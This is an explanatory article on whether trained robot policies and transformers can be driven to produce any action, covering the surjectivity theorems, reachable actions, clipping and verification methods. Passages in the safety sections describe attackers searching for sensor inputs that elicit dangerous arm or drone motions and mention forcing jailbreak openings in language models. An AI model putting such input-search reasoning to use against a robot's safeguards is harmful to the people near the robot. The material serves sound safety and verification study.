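# Can a learned robot policy produce any action? Surjectivity, reachable actions and safety limits

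## What it means for a robot policy to be able to produce an action

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot senses into a command for its motors. In current research it is usually a neural network, whose numerical settings (its weights) come from training on demonstrations or by trial and error. The policy's action space is the set of commands that the robot's interface accepts, such as joint angles or torques within limits. Training makes some of these commands common and others rare. A separate question is whether training can make a command impossible, so that no input produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, put this mathematically by asking whether the trained network is surjective, meaning that every output has an input that produces it. The answer matters to anyone who wants to promise that a robot arm will never swing at full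 speed towards a person, and it depends heavily on what counts as an input and an output.

### From camera to motor

A learned policy controls a robot arm in a loop. At each step, as *rMuscle* (2026) describes it, the robot collects camera images, a written instruction and its joint angles, the policy returns a chunk of several future actions, and the robot carries them out before it observes again. Policies that take images and an instruction and return actions are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The open-source VLA in *OpenVLA* (2024) turns one 224 by 224 pixel image and one instruction into seven numbers. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) lists these as three displacements of the gripper, three rotations, and the gripper's opening.

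The last part of the network, the action head, turns internal features into these numbers. *Physical AI* (2026) describes several kinds. Some heads divide each number's range into bins and pick one, much as a language model picks its next word. A regression head outputs the numbers directly. Generative heads model a distribution of possible actions. For example, a diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it step by step into an action.

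None of this moves a motor yet. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, ran policies on the Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm. Their policy outputs an action 50 times a second, which software converts into a target angle for each joint. A low-level controller, running 1,000 times a second, then computes a torque for each joint:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed + feedforward term

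The feedforward term is a torque that does not depend on the error between target and actual angle. Software caps the resulting torque at the joint's limit and restricts how fast it may change. On a Franka arm, the computed torques finally become electrical currents in the joint servos, according to *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026).

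Suppose the base joint rests at 0 radians and the policy commands 2.8. With an illustrative stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and no feedforward term, the formula gives a torque of 280 newton-metres. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* allows 87 for that joint, so the controller cuts the torque to 87. The torque can also rise by at most 990 newton-metres per second, so reaching 87 takes about 88 milliseconds. In that time, the policy produces four more actions.

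Other set-ups change commands before the controller receives them. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), software clips every rotation command to 0.25 radians. Franka ships optional functions that alter a user's commands to fit the limits of the interface. So "the policy can produce this action" may refer to the network's raw output, the command after clipping, or what the motor does, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

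### Range, preimage and surjectivity

The *range* of a function is the set of outputs it gives over all inputs in a stated set. The *preimage* of an output is the set of inputs that produce it. A function is *surjective* onto a stated output set if its range equals that set, which means every output in the set has a nonempty preimage.

The function x³ is surjective onto the real numbers because every real number has a cube root. The preimage of 8, for example, is the single number 2. The function x² is not surjective onto the reals because it never gives a negative result, so −1 has an empty preimage. The preimage of 4 under x² contains two inputs, 2 and −2. A surjective function can also have several inputs for one output, whereas an injective function has at most one. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) studies injectivity and stresses that an injective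 network can be run backwards only from outputs in its range, which may be a small part of the output space.

Changing either set changes the answer. In the table, clip(x) replaces any value below −1 with −1 and any value above 1 with 1.

| Function | Input set | Output set | Surjective? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x³ | all real numbers | all real numbers | yes |
| x³ | −1 to 1 | all real numbers | no |
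| x² | all real numbers | all real numbers | no |
| x² | all real numbers | zero and above | yes |
| clip(x) | all real numbers | all real numbers | no |
| clip(x) | all real numbers | −1 to 1 | yes |

The two clip rows are the most relevant to robots. A policy that ends in a clipping step can cover every command in the permitted box and nothing outside it. Such a policy is not surjective onto all lists of seven real numbers, but that gives no assurance of safety. Clipping prevents it from commanding a million newton-metres, yet every torque up to the limit of 87 may still have an input that produces it.

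OpenVLA's head divides each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 equal bins between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training actions, which gives 256⁷, or about 72 quadrillion, distinct commands. The network might be surjective onto this finite list, but it can't be surjective onto the continuous box around it, because finitely many points leave almost all of the box uncovered. The most extreme movements in the training data also fall outside the range the bins cover. The gaps between neighbouring commands may not matter in practice, since a motor will move almost identically for either one.

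### Three questions about one arm

Three questions about a dangerous action are easy to confuse. The example is again the action above, which commands the base joint to move from rest at 0 radians to 2.8 radians, about 0.1 radians short of its upper limit.

Some input can produce the command if 2.8 lies in the policy's range over the set of all inputs that anyone could feed into the network. This set includes images that look like television static and joint readings that contradict the picture.

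*Can an input from the operating domain produce the action?* The operating domain is the set of observations and states that the robot's users expect it to encounter. For an arm that sorts cups on a bench, it might contain pictures of that bench under ordinary lighting, each paired with the matching joint angles. The actions a policy produces over a stated set of inputs are its *reachable actions* over that set. Shrinking the input set can remove reachable actions but can't add any, so an action may be reachable over all pixel arrays but not over pictures of the bench.

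Whether the arm can get to 2.8 radians is a question about *reachable states*, the physical states the robot can get into within a stated time from stated starting states. Franka Robotics limits the base joint to an acceleration of 10 radians per second squared and a speed of 2.62 radians per second. From rest, an arm within those limits turns at most 0.97 radians in half a second, so it cannot reach 2.8 radians in that time, even if the policy commands that position at every step. A state includes speed as well as position, and Franka's formula lowers the permitted speed near the end of the joint's travel. At 2.8 radians, the joint may move outwards at only about 0.44 radians per second.

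A small set of actions can also lead to a large set of states. In some of the tasks that Bronars and colleagues trained in simulation, software multiplies the policy's output by a scale factor and adds it to the current joint angle. Given enough steps, such a policy can move a joint to 2.8 radians even if it never commands a change of more than 0.05 radians per step. The arm can also reach positions that the policy never commanded. In *Enabling Dynamic Tracking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hechtl, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe controllers that make an arm behave like a mass on a spring with a damper. Such an arm moves away from its target when something pushes it. Even when nothing touches the arm, it lags behind its targets if the controller is soft enough to be safe in contact and the policy supplies positions without speeds.

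### When a count of dimensions rules coverage out

Simple counting settles the first question in one situation. If the whole signal passes through a layer of only two numbers somewhere between camera and command, and the command has three numbers, the network's outputs fill only a set of volume zero in the three-dimensional action space, regardless of how the rest of the network is built.

The argument assumes that the map from the two numbers to the three is *Lipschitz*, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. If we cut a unit square of inputs into N × N small squares, the two farthest points of each small square are √2/N apart, so its outputs fit inside a ball of radius L√2/N, whose volume is a constant times L³/N³. The N² balls together have a volume of at most a constant times L³/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows, so the outputs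 of the unit square have zero volume. The full plane of inputs consists of countably many unit squares, so its outputs also have zero volume. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives the general proof for any number of inputs smaller than the number of outputs.

Much of this reasoning comes from work on image generators, which turn a short list of random numbers into a large picture. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) points out that linear maps, shifts and the common ReLU step (which replaces negative numbers with zero) cannot raise the dimension, alone or in sequence. For piecewise linear networks, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that the outputs lie in finitely many flat pieces, none with more dimensions than the input. The reasoning requires some smoothness as well as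 continuity, because a continuous curve can fill a square.

A robot policy can output more than seven numbers at once. The policy in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) predicts 15 waypoints at a time for a seven-joint arm, or 105 joint values. If all information passed through a layer of 64 numbers, the policy could not produce every possible 105-number chunk, though the layer's width would not prevent it from producing every possible value of a single seven-number waypoint. A wide enough layer does not guarantee that the policy can produce every chunk, since a network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input.

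The count is a weaker safety guarantee than it looks, because a range with volume zero can still come very close to a forbidden action. *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks* (2018) builds networks with one input and two outputs whose range is a curve that zigzags finely enough to come close to every point of a square. Finer coverage takes a larger network. So there may be no input that produces a forbidden torque exactly, but one that produces a torque within a thousandth of it, and a person beside the arm would not notice the difference.

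Jiang and Haghtalab call a family of networks *almost always surjective* if, for all weight settings except a set of volume zero, the network can produce every output except a set of volume zero. The exception for weights covers unusual cases such as the all-zero network, which training would practically never produce.

### Residual connections and layer normalization

The count applies only if no signal bypasses the narrow layer. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models and VLAs, some signal nearly always does, through a *residual connection*, which adds a layer's input to its output. If a layer receives (1, 2, 3) and computes (0.5, −1, 0.2), the next layer receives the sum, (1.5, 1, 3.2). Because the input is added unchanged, a narrow passage inside the layer does not restrict the whole signal.

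*Layer normalization* rescales a vector to a standard size. For (1, 2, 3), it subtracts the mean, 2, to get (−1, 0, 1), then divides by the root-mean-square of those entries, about 0.82, to get (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The vector (100, 200, 300) gives the same result. Real networks then apply a trained scale and shift, but the output stays within a fixed bound however large the input is.

How much of the output space a network can reach depends heavily on whether it normalizes before or after the residual addition. With *pre-layer normalization*, the layer computes from the rescaled vector, and the residual connection adds the original one. If the layer turns (−1.22, 0, 1.22) into (0.5, −1, 0.2), then the input (1, 2, 3) gives (1.5, 1, 3.2), and the input (100, 200, 300) gives (100.5, 199, 300.2). The layer can shift the vector only by a bounded amount, while the vector itself can have any length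 and direction. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem for transformers relies on this combination. With *post-layer normalization*, the network adds first and rescales afterwards. Leaving out the trained scale and shift, every three-number output then has a fixed length and entries that sum to zero. The points that meet both conditions form a circle, which has no volume in three-dimensional space.

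### Range is not the same as positive probability

The discussion so far assumes a deterministic policy, which gives one action for each input. Many policies instead choose their actions at random. Such a policy has *full support* if every action has some positive probability, which sounds similar to surjectivity but is a different claim.

Full support is easy to achieve. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) mentions action heads that output a mixture of bell curves, and a bell curve is nowhere exactly zero. Suppose a policy centres its curve on 0 radians with a standard deviation of 0.05. A command above 0.5 radians then has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, so at 50 draws a second it would occur on average about once every 80 trillion years. Surjectivity instead means that for every action, some input makes the deterministic policy output exactly that action.

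Full support does not imply surjectivity either, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out. Suppose a head gives three bins probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent under every observation. Random sampling will eventually produce all three bins, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely bin, will produce only the first, so the policy's range is a single action.

Diffusion policies fall between the two cases because their starting noise can be treated as a second input. If the policy adds no further randomness, its action is a function of the observation and the noise. The policy may then be able to produce some actions only for certain noise values, which someone who controls only the scene in front of the camera cannot choose. A definition of the input set therefore has to specify whether it includes the noise.

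### Four views

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what follows for safety. The view closest to Jiang and Haghtalab's is that suitable inputs can elicit almost any action from the usual kinds of network, so safety training alone cannot be a sufficient defence. Others reply that only inputs the robot can actually encounter count, so they would study the actions reachable from inputs in its operating domain. A third group would enforce limits outside the trained weights, using a safety filter that checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. Some roboticists consider it an advantage for a policy to cover every feasible action, because otherwise it may be unable to output a permitted action that a task requires.

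## The case that transformer policies can be made to produce almost any action

Developers who want to keep a model from producing certain outputs usually train it to avoid them, then test it on as many inputs as they can, but an untested input may still produce a forbidden output. Jiang and Haghtalab instead analyze the structure of the network. They conclude that the transformers inside many current robot policies can produce nearly any output, regardless of what training has done to the weights. They published the argument in August 2025 and have since revised it.

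### Why the claim is about almost all weights

A network's design does not fix its weights, so a claim about the design has to specify which weights it covers. A claim about all weights would often be false for trivial reasons. For example, an attention layer, which lets each position in a sequence use information from the others, multiplies its inputs by a matrix V, and if every entry of V is zero, the layer outputs zero for every input. Proving that the claim holds for some weights would be easy but nearly useless, because training might not produce those weights.

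Jiang and Haghtalab therefore allow exceptions only if they have zero volume in the space of weights. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has no inverse exactly when ad = bc. These matrices form a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of 2 × 2 matrices. This surface has zero volume, so a matrix drawn at random from a smooth distribution has an inverse with probability one.

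Training isn't a random draw, however, so it could in principle end on such a surface. Pruning deliberately moves the weights into a set of zero volume by setting small weights to exactly zero. Jiang and Haghtalab assume that trained models almost never end up in the exceptional set, but they don't prove it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that a related property holds both at initialization and after training, namely that different prompts give a transformer language model different internal representations.

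The standard also doesn't account for how large an input has to be. If V is the single number 0.000001, it has an inverse, but a layer that only multiplies by V needs an input of 2.8 million to output 2.8.

The theorem at the centre of the argument avoids the problem of exceptional weights altogether, because it holds for every weight setting.

### Why a bounded layer cannot remove an output

Theorem 3.1 concerns a single layer with pre-layer normalization and a residual connection:

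g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here x is a list of d numbers, LN is layer normalization, and f is the function the layer applies to the rescaled list. f can be any continuous function whose output has the same length as x, such as attention or a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for every list y there is an input x with g(x) = y.

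The proof first limits the size of the computed part. Layer normalization keeps LN(x) within a fixed distance of zero however large x is, and a continuous function has bounded outputs on a closed, bounded region. So the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some fixed number M.

The next step rearranges the equation. An input x satisfies g(x) = y exactly when

x = y − f(LN(x))

Let F(x) be the right-hand side. Any fixed point of F, meaning a point x where F(x) = x, is a preimage of y, so it remains to show that F has one.

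By the triangle inequality, F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. F therefore maps the solid ball around zero with radius R = ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous function from a solid ball into itself has at least one fixed point. Since F is continuous, it has a fixed point in this ball, which is the input we wanted.

A case with a single number shows the steps at work. Layer normalization would turn any single number into zero, because it subtracts the mean, so the example puts another bounded continuous function in place of f(LN(x)):

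h(x) = −1.5x / (1 + |x|)

This function pulls every input towards zero by less than 1.5. It could represent a layer trained to damp large commands. Suppose the target is 2.8, the dangerous joint command from the previous section. Then M = 1.5, R = 2.8 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.3, and F(x) = 2.8 + 1.5x / (1 + |x|).

F is about 1.54 at −5.3, which is greater than the input, and about 4.06 at 5.3, which is less than the input. Since F is continuous, it must equal its own input somewhere between −5.3 and 5.3. It does so at 4, because 2.8 + 1.5 × 4/5 = 4. The input 4 does produce 2.8, since g(4) = 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. Without the damping, the input that produces 2.8 is 2.8 itself, so the damping moves the preimage to 4 but does not remove it.

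Both conditions on the computed part are necessary. If it were unbounded, it could equal −x, which would cancel the residual connection and make the output zero for every input. If it were discontinuous, a jump could leave a gap in the outputs. For example, a layer that adds 1 to every input of zero or more and subtracts 1 from every negative input never outputs 0.5. The usual formula for layer normalization is undefined when all entries of x are equal, because it divides by their spread, which is then zero, but practical implementations add a small constant to the spread, which makes the function continuous. The proof also works for other bounded, continuous normalizations, such as RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean.

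A transformer passes a sequence of vectors through many layers. Jiang and Haghtalab treat all the vectors in the sequence as one long list and repeat the same proof. They then extend the result to many layers using the fact that a chain of surjective functions is surjective. To find an input that produces a desired final output, one would find an input to the last layer that gives that output, then an input to the second-last layer that gives that input, and so on back to the first layer.

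The same bound limits how far a transformer can move anything. If the computed parts in the L layers of a stack have bounds M₁ to M_L, then at every position i in the sequence:

‖outputᵢ − inputᵢ‖ ≤ M₁ + M₂ + … + M_L = C

The constant C depends on the weights but not on the input, so a preimage of a given output lies within distance C of that output in the space of internal vectors.

The theorem is less informative about learned behaviour than it may sound, because the residual connection already reaches every output on its own, and the theorem shows that a bounded learned computation can't undo this. It applies equally to a fully trained network, one with random weights, and one whose layers compute nothing, so that g(x) = x. Jiang and Haghtalab accept this point. They deliberately separate whether an attacker can elicit an output from how capable the model is, and note that even the identity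 function is surjective.

### Solving for a robot's observations one step at a time

A robot policy produces a sequence of actions, and its own earlier actions are often among its inputs. Theorem 4.2 covers this arrangement. Writing a for observations and b for actions, Jiang and Haghtalab consider a policy that computes

b₁ = Rob(a₁)
b₂ = Rob(a₁, b₁, a₂)
b₃ = Rob(a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃)

and so on, where Rob is a stack of transformer layers with pre-layer normalization. They show that for almost any sequence of actions, there is a sequence of observations that makes the policy produce those actions in that order.

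The first action depends only on the first observation, so by the earlier results some a₁ gives the desired b₁. With a₁ and b₁ fixed, only a₂ can vary at the second step. The transformer is *causal*, meaning each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so changing a₂ doesn't affect the internal vectors at earlier positions. In every layer, the residual connection carries the vector at the last position forward and a bounded term is added to it, as in Theorem 3.1, so some a₂ gives the desired b₂. The same reasoning gives a₃, a₄ and so on.

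The one-number example extends to two steps if the damping also depends on the previous action:

bₜ = aₜ − 1.5(aₜ + bₜ₋₁) / (1 + |aₜ + bₜ₋₁|)

with b₀ = 0. Suppose someone wants the commands 2.8 and then −2.8. The first observation must be 4, as before. For the second step, an observation of −2.8 works, because it cancels the previous action inside the brackets and the damping disappears. Observations of −2.3 and −3.3 work as well, so the attacker here has three choices.

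The theorem's model is based on the walking controller that Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) describe in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, which later appeared in *Science Robotics*. The robot is Digit, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall that weighs 45 kilograms. Its policy is a small causal transformer with four blocks, internal vectors of 192 numbers and 1.4 million weights. It takes in the last 16 steps of observations and actions. It outputs target positions for 16 joints 50 times a second, along with settings for how firmly eight leg joints follow their targets. A controller running 1,000 times a second turns these into motor torques.

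Radosavovic and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation. They first trained a teacher policy that had access to the full state of the simulated world, then trained the final policy partly to imitate the teacher and partly by trial and error. They saw no falls in a week of full-day outdoor tests. This is good evidence that this kind of network can control a real robot, so the network is a fair example for the theorem.

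The theorem fits this robot less closely than Jiang and Haghtalab suggest. They give a video clip played to the robot as an example of a suitable input sequence, but Digit's policy uses no camera. Its inputs are measurements of the robot's own joints and motion, plus a desired walking speed and turning rate. The policy also combines each observation with an action into a single vector. It uses MLPs to encode its inputs and to produce its final actions, and the theorem covers only the transformer between them. The policy produces 50 actions a second, so dictating one second of movement would take 50 consecutive observations. An error in one action could also spoil later ones, because each action influences the next.

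### Networks that miss part of the output space

Without a residual connection and normalization, coverage often fails. Take a network with two hidden units that use the ReLU step:

f(x) = p · ReLU(x) + q · ReLU(−x)

If p = 1 and q = −1, then f(x) = x, which is surjective. If p = q = 1, then f(x) = |x|, which is never negative and so is not surjective. Small changes to p and q don't alter either conclusion, so surjective and non-surjective networks each occupy a positive volume of weight space. Plain ReLU networks are therefore not almost always surjective.

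For larger networks, Jiang and Haghtalab explain that ReLU outputs are never negative, so the hidden layer's output vector cannot point in every direction. When the next matrix maps these limited directions into the output space, it may leave whole regions uncovered, particularly far from zero. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use in their MLPs, has the same problem because it never falls below about −0.17.

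Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor instead of replacing them with zero, so a single unit can output any value. An early version of Jiang and Haghtalab's paper contains a flawed proof that two-layer networks with this activation are almost always surjective if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. The result holds when the widths are equal, because each step then almost always has an inverse, but it fails for wider hidden layers. For example, with a factor of 0.01, LeakyReLU(x) + LeakyReLU(−x) equals 0.99|x|, which is never negative, and the output still has a lower bound after small changes to the weights. The mistake doesn't affect Theorem 3.1, whose proof uses no such network, but it means that plain MLPs have no general guarantee of surjectivity.

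Ordinary attention fails for a different reason. At each position, it outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the inputs. The *softmax* function turns a list of scores into these weights, which are positive and sum to one, and it gives low scores exponentially small weights. If the earlier inputs are fixed, the output at the newest position can be very large only if the new input is large. But for many settings of the model's parameters, there are directions in which a larger input gets a more negative score with itself, and its weight shrinks faster than the input grows.

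Suppose the only earlier input is 0 and the new input a has a score of −a² with itself. If V is 1, the attention layer outputs a / (1 + exp(a²)) at the new position. This is about 0.22 for an input of 0.5 and about 0.04 for an input of 2, and it never exceeds 0.28. In a pre-normalized layer with a residual connection, however, attention only adds a bounded amount to the input, so the layer as a whole is surjective again.

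*Linear attention* drops the softmax and multiplies by the scores directly, mainly to save computation on long sequences. Theorem 3.5 concerns one such design, the retention layer, and establishes that it is almost always surjective even without a residual connection. With single numbers, all weights set to 1 and no fading of older inputs, its first two outputs are

b₁ = a₁³
b₂ = a₁²a₂ + a₂³

Setting a₁ = 2 gives the first output, 8, and turns the second equation into 4a₂ + a₂³ = 5, which a₂ = 1 solves. A solution always exists because the cubic term runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

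With longer vectors, each step requires solving b = Mx + (xᵀNx)x, where the matrix M summarizes the earlier inputs, N combines the layer's weights, and xᵀNx is a single number. Jiang and Haghtalab solve it with the *Brouwer degree*, which counts an equation's solutions inside a region, each as +1 or −1 depending on whether the function preserves or reverses orientation there. The total stays the same when the function changes continuously, as long as no solution crosses the region's boundary. So they gradually shrink the term Mx to zero and study the simpler equation that remains.

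In some directions xᵀNx may be zero, and solutions can then escape to infinity along them. Jiang and Haghtalab replace the function near those directions with one that keeps growing. They argue that the replacement is harmless for almost every b, which is why the result includes the word "almost". They expect the same method to work for Mamba-2 and RWKV-6, two other designs that process sequences without softmax attention.

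Placing the normalization after the residual connection confines a layer's output to a thin surface, as the previous section explained, but the layer may still reach every point on that surface. For a simple family of MLPs with GeLU and no constant terms, Jiang and Haghtalab show that the outputs before normalization almost always include a small region around zero. This region contains vectors in every direction, and normalization rescales them to the required length, so the layer reaches the whole surface. They leave open whether the same is true of stacked layers, because the second layer would receive inputs only from the surface, not the whole space.

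### When outputs become the next inputs

The most important negative result is that surjectivity fails when a transformer's outputs are fed back as its inputs (Theorem B.3). The paper's revision adds this theorem. The early version notes only that its theorems do not apply directly to language models that generate text this way.

The inequality for a transformer stack gives the reason. If the output bₜ becomes the input at the next position, the network can move it by at most C before it emerges as the next output:

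‖bₜ₊₁ − bₜ‖ ≤ C

Therefore, no starting input can produce a sequence in which two consecutive outputs are more than C apart. These impossible sequences fill a region of infinite volume. In the one-number example, C is 1.5, so an output of 2.8 can only be followed by one between 1.3 and 4.3, which rules out the sequence 2.8, −2.8.

Theorem 4.2 allowed that sequence, and the two results are consistent. In the robot policy, the residual connection at each step starts from a new observation. The next action must lie within C of that observation, but an attacker who controls the observations can place them anywhere. The attacker loses this freedom once the observations stop. The negative result would therefore apply to a robot that plans many actions from a single observation and feeds each one back as the next input, provided it feeds back the vectors themselves.

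Many systems don't feed their output vector directly back in. A language model, for example, uses it to select a word, then feeds in a separate stored vector for that word. The inequality still bounds how far each output vector can be from the last word's vector, but the next word's stored vector can be any distance away. Theorem B.3 therefore doesn't rule out any sentence a language model might write, and it isn't a safety guarantee for policies that write their actions as tokens.

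Knowing that a network is not surjective gives no evidence that it is safe, as the clipping example showed. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that a network may be unable to produce some harmless outputs and still be able to produce every harmful one.

### What follows for safety training

Jiang and Haghtalab distinguish two ways to prevent harmful outputs. Developers can train restrictions into a model's weights or filter its outputs afterwards. Training is attractive because it adds no delay when the model runs and doesn't waste outputs by discarding them. They conclude that surjectivity is further evidence that training alone is not a sufficient defence.

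The argument is strongest against absolute guarantees. Suppose a developer claims that, after safety training, no input can make the transformer output the vector for a dangerous command. If every layer has the form in Theorem 3.1, that claim is false, and more data or a better training objective cannot make it true. The developer would have to change the architecture or add a safeguard outside the transformer.

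The theorem is a weaker objection to a safety promise that covers only inputs that actually occur. Consider a layer whose computed part cancels any input between −10 and 10, and shifts larger inputs by 10 towards zero. This part is continuous and bounded, so the theorem applies, and an input of 12.8 does produce an output of 2.8. But every input between −10 and 10 produces zero. If the robot's sensors never deliver a value above 10, training has in practice removed the dangerous command. So the theorem is compatible with safety training that works on every input the robot will meet, and with training that fails on most of them.

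Jiang and Haghtalab think the problem is more serious for robots than for text because an attacker may already know the harmful output. Someone who wants a language model to reveal a dangerous recipe usually doesn't have the recipe, so they can't specify the output to search for, and knowing that some input produces it is little help. But someone who wants a drone to hit an object at destructive speed may be able to work out the required trajectory in advance, then search for inputs that produce it.

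The contrast is only partial. Some attacks on language models aim only to force an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", after which the model supplies the harmful content. The attacker knows the opening, so this part of the attack fits the theory. With a robot, an attacker who knows the desired trajectory may not know the commands that would produce it. The same joint targets move an arm differently if it starts from another position or if something pushes it, and a person nearby may move. Still, an attacker who wants only a fast, violent swing may not need much precision, so the basic point about knowledge seems right.

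Brouwer's theorem shows that F has a fixed point, and so that an input exists for a given output, but it gives no procedure for finding that input. The obvious method, applying F repeatedly, can fail even when the input is a single number. For example, if a layer adds 2x / (1 + |x|) to its input x and the target output is 0, then F(x) = −2x / (1 + |x|). Starting from 1, the method alternates between −1 and 1 and never reaches the correct answer, 0. Repeatedly halving an interval easily solves the one-number case, but this doesn't extend simply to vectors with hundreds of entries.

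Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that the search may be intractable in the worst case. They argue that this offers little protection, because an attacker needs only some harmful outputs, and the many successful attacks on language models suggest that computation is rarely the obstacle. They also recovered input vectors for chosen sentences from GPT-2, an older language model. This is reasonable evidence that such searches often succeed when the attacker has the network's weights and can choose its internal input vectors freely, but it doesn't show that anyone can do the same through a robot's sensors.

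The whole case depends on being free to choose those vectors. The proofs let each input be any list of numbers of the right length, but a language model's input vectors come from a fixed vocabulary, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out. This restriction can matter a great deal. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove, under assumptions they regard as practical, that directly altering a language model's internal vectors pushes them outside the set that the model can reach from text prompts. A robot policy similarly computes its internal vectors from camera images and sensor readings, and the choice of a₂ in Theorem 4.2 doesn't guarantee that any image or reading corresponds to it.

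## The case that only the inputs a robot can meet should count

The layer in the previous section cancels every input between −10 and 10, and it outputs the dangerous joint command only for an input of 12.8. People who verify neural controllers would want to know whether the robot's sensors can ever deliver 12.8. If the sensors can't, the existence of this preimage is not a defect in the robot.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into its definition of a system. The definition includes an operating domain, the region over which the system is to be certified, and assumes that the robot stays inside it. Verifying a policy then means proving that every input in the domain leads to an allowed action, or that the robot only reaches allowed states.

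Such a proof is compatible with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, as the previous section explained. The view therefore depends on whether anyone can specify the domain and carry out such proofs for real robots.

### Bounding the actions over a box of inputs

Because tests always leave some inputs untried, verification software pushes whole sets of inputs through the network. Take a policy with one input and two ReLU units,

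u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

whose input x lies between 0 and 2. Up to x = 1, the second unit outputs zero, so u = x. From there on, u = x − (x − 1) = 1. The reachable actions are exactly the interval [0, 1].

The simplest automatic method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Here ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so the computed range for their difference is [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This is an over-approximation, three times as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic doesn't use the fact that both units receive the same x. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first unit and x = 2 in the second.

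Splitting the input box at x = 1 helps a little. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the left half and [0, 2] for the right half. If the software also keeps each unit's output as a linear expression in x, it gets u = x on the left and u = x − (x − 1) = 1 on the right. Together the halves then give the exact range, [0, 1].

Suppose that every action between −0.5 and 1.5 is safe. The policy is then safe, but the interval [−1, 2] does not prove it, because an over-approximation proves safety only when it fits inside the safe set. When it doesn't fit, the policy may be safe or unsafe. An over-approximation can also be much too wide. For the layer with the cancelled inputs, interval arithmetic over inputs from −10 to 10 gives a range of −20 to 20, although the layer's only output there is 0.

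Splitting until every ReLU is on or off is rarely practical, since n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. *Linear bound propagation* keeps the linear expressions without splitting, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number h, then ReLU(z) lies on or below the line h(z − l)/(h − l), which joins the two ends of its graph, and on or above any line αz with α between 0 and 1.

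In the example, the second unit's input z = x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2, or x/2. The first unit's input is never negative, so that unit simply outputs x. Substituting the lines gives

u ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0

u ≤ x − α(x − 1)

With α = 0, the upper bound is x, which reaches 2. With α = 1, the upper bound is 1 everywhere, and the method finds the exact range without a split. Because the choice of slope affects the bound so much, modern tools search for good slopes automatically. In a deeper network, the software substitutes lines layer by layer until it has one linear function of the inputs above each output and one below. Finding the extremes of a linear function over a box takes little computation because they lie at corners.

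If no choice of slopes proves the claimed limit, *branch-and-bound* splits the problem, either by cutting the input box or by fixing a ReLU as on or off, and bounds each part again. It keeps splitting only the parts whose bounds don't yet prove the limit. In the example with α stuck at 0, the upper bound of 2 doesn't prove that u stays below 1.5. Cutting at x = 1 lowers the bound to 1 in both halves, which is enough to prove it. If the claimed limit were 0.9, the software could try x = 1.5, find that u = 1, and report a counterexample.

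### From actions to states

Most safety requirements concern where the robot ends up, so the analysis has to include its motion. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) starts with a set of possible states. Its method bounds the policy's actions over this set, uses the equations of motion to compute a new set containing every possible next state, and then repeats from the new set. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region and the last lies inside a goal region, a robot starting anywhere in the first set is safe for the number of steps computed.

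Errors can grow quickly in this loop. Suppose a robot on a line uses the policy u = x, and each step moves it from x to x − 0.5u. Each step halves its distance from zero, so if it starts in [−1, 1], it is within about 0.03 of zero after five steps. A crude analysis bounds the action between −1 and 1, then allows any action in that range at any position. It therefore includes action −1 at position 1, which the policy never outputs there and which would move the robot to 1.5. The computed interval grows to [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about [−7.6, 7.6] after five. That is 243 times too wide, and it makes a stable robot look unstable. If the software keeps the action as an expression in x, each step becomes x − 0.5x and the answer is exact.

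More careful methods still lose some precision at every step. They fit a simple shape around the next set of states, and the following step starts from that shape, including the corners that the robot can't reach. A larger set also gives each ReLU a wider range of inputs, which loosens the linear bounds on its output.

Everett and colleagues measured these losses in 2021 on a double integrator, a standard test system with a position and a speed, in which the policy chooses the acceleration. They trained a network with two hidden layers of five neurons to imitate a conventional controller, then bounded the system's motion over five steps. In the table, an error of 34 means the computed set has 35 times the area of the smallest box around the simulated states.

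| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network and motion bounded separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Earlier joint method (semidefinite programming) | 42.57 | 207 |
| The same, with the starting set cut into 16 parts | 670.26 | 12 |
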